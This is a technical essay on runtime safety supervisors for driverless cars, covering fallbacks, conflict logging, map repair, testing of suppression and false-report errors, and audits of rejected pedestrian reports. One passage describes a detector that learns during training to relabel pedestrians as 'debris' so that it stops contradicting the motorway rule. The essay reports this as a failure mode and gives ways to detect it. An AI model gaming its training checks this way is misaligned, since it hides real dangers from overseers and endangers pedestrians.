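Many of these methods assume that the system always has a safe fallback, usually stopping. A car that stops in a live motorway lane may be hit from behind, and the danger lasts as long as it stands there. If an unnecessary stop counted as a loss of 200 on the scale used earlier, the car should stop only when the probability of a pedestrian is above about 17%. One report would justify slowing, but stopping would require two independent reports. An aircraft in flight can't stop, and the Schiaparelli lander couldn't postpone its landing while its software worked out which measurement was wrong.

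Blocking every action isn't a safe answer in such settings. The simulated aircraft on the taxiway kept rolling forward whatever it did, so a shield that allowed no action would in practice have left the choice to chance or to a default that nobody had examined. Scarbro and colleagues describe older shields that judge each action against the safest one available, so that at least one always remains. Those shields can't guarantee safety, because even the best available action may be bad. Where there is no safe fallback, the supervisor should still compare the remaining actions with each other, including carrying on, by how bad the outcomes of each could be and how likely they are.

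It is better for a car to avoid situations where it has no feasible fallback. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) mentions driving methods that check whether a fallback is feasible before the car begins a manoeuvre. A car could apply the same check to a stretch of road. Where the hard shoulder ends and traffic is close behind, it has nowhere to pull over if a report arrives, so it should leave a longer gap and slow down gradually before it gets there.

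## Repairing the system and testing the supervisor

Once the car has passed the place where its detector reported a pedestrian, engineers can examine the conflict without time pressure. A single conflict rarely shows what to repair, because about 99% of single reports of a pedestrian on the motorway are false even when the detector, the map and the rule all work as well as their designers expected. The engineers therefore need records of many conflicts, and tests that don't rely on the supervisor's decisions.

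### What to record at each conflict

A useful record has five parts:

- *Raw data*: the unprocessed output of every sensor, from a few seconds before the report to a few seconds after
- *Report*: the score for every label, and the version of the software that produced it
- *Opposing rule*: the rule or map entry that the report contradicted, and the date when someone last confirmed it
- *Verdict*: what the supervisor concluded, with what probability, and what the car did
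- *Later evidence*: what other sensors, later cars or human reviewers found at the same place

The raw data matters most, because nobody can recheck a report from its label alone. NASA could recover its flagged ozone readings only because it had kept them. Storage isn't a serious obstacle. In ten million situations of three seconds each, or about 8,300 hours of driving, the detector in the running example reports a pedestrian about 10,100 times. Keeping ten seconds of data for each report would mean storing about 28 hours of data.

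*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls for a similar trail in groups of language-model agents. The trail would link each claim to the source of its evidence, the intermediate beliefs, the operation that changed them and the cause of the change. Li, Wang and colleagues also warn that a system can store an early error as an assumption and later mistake it for confirmation.

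Engineers could bias a supervisor's prior by estimating it from the supervisor's own verdicts. Suppose they re-estimate how common pedestrians are by counting the ones the supervisor accepted. With one sensor and the correct prior, the supervisor rejects all 95 true reports in ten million situations. The count is therefore zero, and the engineers might set the prior to zero, which no later report could raise. They should record each verdict separately from what later evidence showed, and estimate frequencies only from the later evidence.

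The log should record rejections as well as acceptances. Cochinescu (2026), in *Truth for Believable AI*, built such a log for a small language model that users could correct. The program accepted a correction to a stored belief if its confidence in that belief was below 0.75 or if a separate collection of documents supported the correction. Otherwise it kept the belief and logged the rejection. It accepted only 44% of the true corrections to beliefs it held and 15% of the false ones. The test covered only 60 facts, but it shows the value of logging rejections, because without them nobody could have calculated the second figure or gone back to the corrections the program should have accepted.

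### What repeated conflicts point to

Repeated conflicts can come from an outdated fact, a missing exception or a fault in the perceiver. Each cause tends to leave a different pattern in the records.

| Cause | Where the conflicts occur | Evidence that would confirm it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale fact | At one place, for every car, from some date onwards | Signs and lane markings there also contradict the map | Correct the map entry and record when the road changed |
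| Missing exception | At many places that share a circumstance, such as a stopped vehicle | A different kind of sensor, or a person watching the video, confirms the pedestrians | Add the exception and keep the general rule |
| Perceiver fault | In one car, one software version or one kind of weather | Other sensors find nobody, and the video shows a shadow or a sign | Repair or retrain the perceiver, and correct its error rates |

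The patterns can suggest the wrong cause. A new road sign that looks like a person will cause errors in every car with the same detector, at one place and from one date onwards, just as a stale map entry would. Checking the video, or getting a report from a car with a different detector, would distinguish the two causes.

Engineers also have to allow for chance. If cars pass one stretch of motorway 1,000 times, the detector should give about one false report there. Assuming that the errors are independent, five or more would occur by chance on about 1 stretch in 270, so a network of 10,000 such stretches would have about 37 suspicious places with nothing wrong. Eight or more would occur by chance on only about 1 stretch in 100,000, so eight is a better trigger for an investigation on a network of that size.

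A program can also revise its own rules when they fail. In *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (2023), an agent learns rules that predict the effects of its actions, then stops learning and monitors its predictions. It starts learning again if the same rule fails a set number of times in a row (two in the paper), or if the same situation keeps leading to wrong predictions.

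This trigger suits a world that has changed permanently, because the old rule then fails every time. It would work poorly for finding exceptions to the motorway rule, because that rule holds in about 99,999 situations between one real pedestrian and the next, and each success would reset the count. To find a rare exception, engineers have to group the failures by circumstance and compare the failure rate in each circumstance with the rate elsewhere.

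The repair should be as narrow as the evidence allows. If the confirmed pedestrians were all beside stopped vehicles, the engineers should add an exception for stopped vehicles rather than delete the rule. They can test the new rule on the stored conflicts before putting it in a car. An exception that is too broad will turn many correct rejections into acceptances, and the records will show which ones.

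### Map repair as a worked case

Researchers have studied the repair of stale facts most closely for the maps in driverless cars. In *Trust, but Verify*, Lambert and Hays (2021) published the first collection of sensor recordings that capture real changes to the road since it was mapped, drawn from thousands of hours of driving in six North American cities. They divided the city streets into squares 30 metres wide and looked at those that cars had visited at least five times in five months. Depending on the city, between 0.7 and 7 in every 1,000 of these squares had a new lane layout or pedestrian crossing. The figures don't cover motorways.

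Real changes were too rare to train on, so Lambert and Hays edited correct maps to create artificial ones, for example by deleting a crossing. They used these to train networks to detect whether a map still matched the camera images. One of the best networks averaged 84% accuracy on artificial changes but 72% on real ones. It correctly classified 67% of the real changes visible in the images and 78% of the unchanged scenes.

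A single alarm from this network is weak evidence of a change. Lambert and Hays estimate that a car has about a 1 in 18,000 chance of being at a changed square at any given time. If the network raises an alarm at 67% of changed squares and 22% of unchanged ones, only about 1 alarm in 6,000 is correct. Each alarm multiplies the odds of a change by about 3, so it would take nine alarms from independent drives to make a change more likely than not. Drives past the same misleading shadow aren't independent, so the drives would need to be at different times of day.

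Systems that repair maps therefore combine many drives. *RTMap* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the parts of a map into those that match what the car's sensors detect, those that are out of date and those that are new. A central computer then merges the results from several cars, giving less weight to uncertain positions. On straight roads, the map's accuracy score was 45.6 out of 100 after the second drive and 57.6 after the third, compared with 39.9 for the best method that used a single drive.

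Those scores come from only six straight-road clips and measure the whole map, not just the parts that had changed. RTMap was much weaker at detecting changes. It recognised 48.9% of real changes to pedestrian crossings and 66.0% of unchanged scenes, when random guessing would get 50% of each. Du and colleagues leave the problem of telling a lasting change from a temporary obstruction, such as a parked lorry hiding a crossing, for future work.

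*ArgoTweak* (Wild, Valencia and Jensfelt, 2025) breaks each repair into small labelled edits, such as adding a lane, deleting a crossing or changing a lane marking. An engineer can check each edit separately, which would be much harder with a whole new map. The paper's artificial changes, made by hand to resemble real ones, also worked better for training than scripted changes. A network trained on scripted changes had a gap of 36.0 percentage points between its accuracy on scripted and on real changes. With the handmade changes, the gap was 3.5 points.

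Even a well-maintained map can be wrong when a car needs it. *Uni-PrevPredMap* (2025) lists several reasons: the car's position estimate may be off, updates may arrive late, the map may not cover the area, or the road may have just changed. A supervisor should therefore still treat its map as fallible after every repair.

### When training removes the alarm

A detector trained on the thousands of recorded conflicts until it stops contradicting the rules may still misperceive its input, because a network can satisfy the rules through a reasoning shortcut. The network described earlier did this when it got the formula right while misreading the digits.

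*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* illustrates this with sums. A network classifies pictures of single digits, and its training checks only whether the digits it predicts for each pair add up to the right total. The two training examples are pictures of 2 and 3, with a total of 5, and pictures of 4 and 5, with a total of 9.

| Picture | Correct reading | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
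| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Total of the first pair | 2 + 3 = 5 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Total of the second pair | 4 + 5 = 9 | 3 + 6 = 9 |

The shortcut misreads every digit but still gets every total right, so both networks have the same training score. More pictures of the same two pairs wouldn't distinguish them. The known remedies add another source of information, and each has limits.

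- *More varied examples.* If the training also includes 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, the network has to read 5 correctly, and then 4, 3 and 2 as well. In a real task, the necessary combinations may be rare or unknown.
- *A second task.* If the network must also get the product right, this shortcut fails, because 3 × 6 is 18 and not 20. But a network that swapped 2 and 3 would still pass, since the order changes neither the sum nor the product.
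- *Labels for the concepts themselves.* People can label each digit, which is the most direct remedy. It is expensive, and a flexible network may still go wrong on combinations that nobody labelled.
- *Redrawing the input.* Training can require a second network to redraw each picture from its label. This catches a network that gives two different digits the same label, but not the shortcut above, which gives each digit its own.
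- *Comparing several networks.* Engineers can train several networks to the same accuracy and compare their concepts. Disagreement is a sign of shortcuts, but the networks may also all have learned the same one.

Remedies that work on digits may not be enough for driving scenes. According to the same survey, researchers have tried four remedies on real dashcam images, and none removed every shortcut, even when people had labelled the concepts.

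The motorway rule creates a worse problem than the sums do, because the correct readings of the sums satisfied the rules. A detector penalised for breaking the motorway rule can learn to label people as "debris". The car would still brake for objects in its lane, so this detector would score better in training than an accurate one, which the rule would penalise. Training on more examples under the same rule wouldn't help.

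The supervisor would then no longer be alerted to the conflict and might predict that the "debris" will stay still. To prevent this, the designer should keep rules with exceptions out of the detector's training and have people label the motorway images without reference to the rule. After any retraining, engineers should run the detector on a fixed set of images of people on motorways. If conflicts on the road have become rarer but the detector still finds as many of those people, it has probably improved. If it finds fewer, it may have learned to suppress those detections.

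### A plan for testing both errors

A test of the supervisor should report two figures: the share of real pedestrians it suppresses and the share of false reports it accepts. A single accuracy figure barely reflects the first, because almost no motorway situations include a pedestrian. Map repair has the same problem. One network that Wild and colleagues trained scored 77.5 out of 100 overall, with 79.0 on the parts of the map that hadn't changed and 14.7 on the parts that had.

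The tester should also break down the first figure by strength of evidence and record what the car did. Rejecting a pedestrian whom only one sensor has reported isn't a fault in the supervisor's reasoning, but failing to slow down would be.

#### Paired scenes

To find out what the anomaly itself changes, the tester can use pairs of scenes that differ in nothing else, as *CounterCount* did with its ordinary and altered images. Two kinds of pair are useful here:

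- The same motorway recording with and without a person in it. This tests whether the detector reports the person and whether the supervisor accepts the report.
- The same recording of a person with two different maps, one showing a motorway and the other a town street. The sensor data is identical, so any difference in the verdict comes from the supervisor's prior knowledge.

In the second kind of pair, the supervisor should need more evidence on the motorway than in the town. If no amount of evidence is enough on the motorway, the designer has probably set the motorway prior to zero by accident.

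Editing a scene can leave traces that a network learns to detect. Lambert and Hays trained one network on maps alone. It scored 84% on artificial changes, the same as the network that was given a view of the road, apparently by recognising edited maps. On real changes it scored 54%, close to guessing. A detector might similarly respond to the blurred edge around a pasted person. The tester should therefore edit both recordings in a pair, for example by pasting a traffic cone into the one without a person, and should confirm some of the results with actors or dummies on a closed road.

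#### Separate faults

The tester should inject sensor faults and rule errors independently, so that every combination occurs.

| | Sensors working | Sensor fault injected |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule correct here** | Empty road: drive on | Phantom pedestrian: reject the report once other sensors find nobody |
| **Rule wrong here** | Real pedestrian: accept the report when the evidence is strong enough | Real pedestrian and a blinded camera: slow down and rely on the other sensors |

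A supervisor that always trusted its rule would pass a test containing only sensor faults, and one that always trusted its sensors would pass a test containing only rule errors. If sensor faults occurred only where the rule was correct, engineers could unknowingly tune the supervisor to treat any sign of a fault as proof that the road was empty, so a wet lens would make it ignore a person whom the radar had found.

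#### How many trials are enough

Suppose the supervisor suppresses none of the pedestrians in 300 trials. If its true suppression rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be

(1 − p)^300

With p at 1%, this is about 5%. So if 300 trials produce no failures, the upper limit on the true rate is about 1%, at 95% confidence. With no failures, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of trials, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. If the supervisor suppressed one pedestrian in 300 trials, the limit would rise to about 1.6%.

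This calculation treats the trials as independent, but 300 frames from one recording are closer to a single trial. Results from 300 daytime scenes also don't guarantee anything about performance at night.

Testing for accepted false reports takes far more trials, but they are easier to arrange. With two independent sensors, the supervisor in the running example accepts a phantom in about 1 of 1,000,000 situations. Showing that the rate is no higher than that would take about three million empty situations without an error, or 2,500 hours of driving. Ordinary driving includes plenty of empty road, whereas testers have to stage almost every pedestrian.

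### Auditing the rejected reports

A company's operating records are a poor measure of suppression because they mostly capture the opposite error, accepting false reports. When the supervisor accepts a false report, the car brakes for nothing and passengers notice. When it rejects a true one, the person is usually clear of the car's path or gets out of the way, so the car drives on, nobody complains, and the log shows one more rejected report among thousands. Engineers who respond only to complaints will keep raising the supervisor's threshold for accepting reports, and the records will make this look like an improvement.

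The remedy is to check a random sample of the rejected reports against the raw data. In the running example, 95 of about 10,095 single reports are real, or about 0.9%. The chance that a random audit of 300 finds at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.0094)^300 ≈ 94%

On average it would find about three. An audit of 600 would have a 99.7% chance of finding at least one.

The number of real reports found can also be used to check the supervisor's figures. If 12 of the 300 reports turned out to be real, that would be 4%, over four times the expected share. Either pedestrians are more common than 1 in 100,000 situations, or the detector gives fewer false reports than the designer assumed. Either way, the supervisor has been giving reports too little weight. Finding none would be much weaker evidence that the figures are wrong, since that happens in about 6% of audits even when they are all right.

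Reviewers should see the recordings without the supervisor's verdict, because someone who knows that 99% of rejections are correct may stop looking carefully. The engineers can mix in some recordings known to show a person and count how many the reviewers miss. The engineers may also want to check every rejection that occurred beside a stopped vehicle, where real pedestrians are more likely, but they should keep those results separate because only the random sample shows how common suppression is overall.

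An audit of reports can't find pedestrians the detector never reported. There are only five of them in ten million situations, so a random sample of 300 recordings without a report would have about a 1 in 7,000 chance of including one. Engineers need to start from other records, such as breakdown calls, police logs and road-work schedules, which show when and where people were on foot, and then look up what passing cars recorded there. This search can also expose a detector that has learned to label people as debris, because the search doesn't require the detector to have reported a person.
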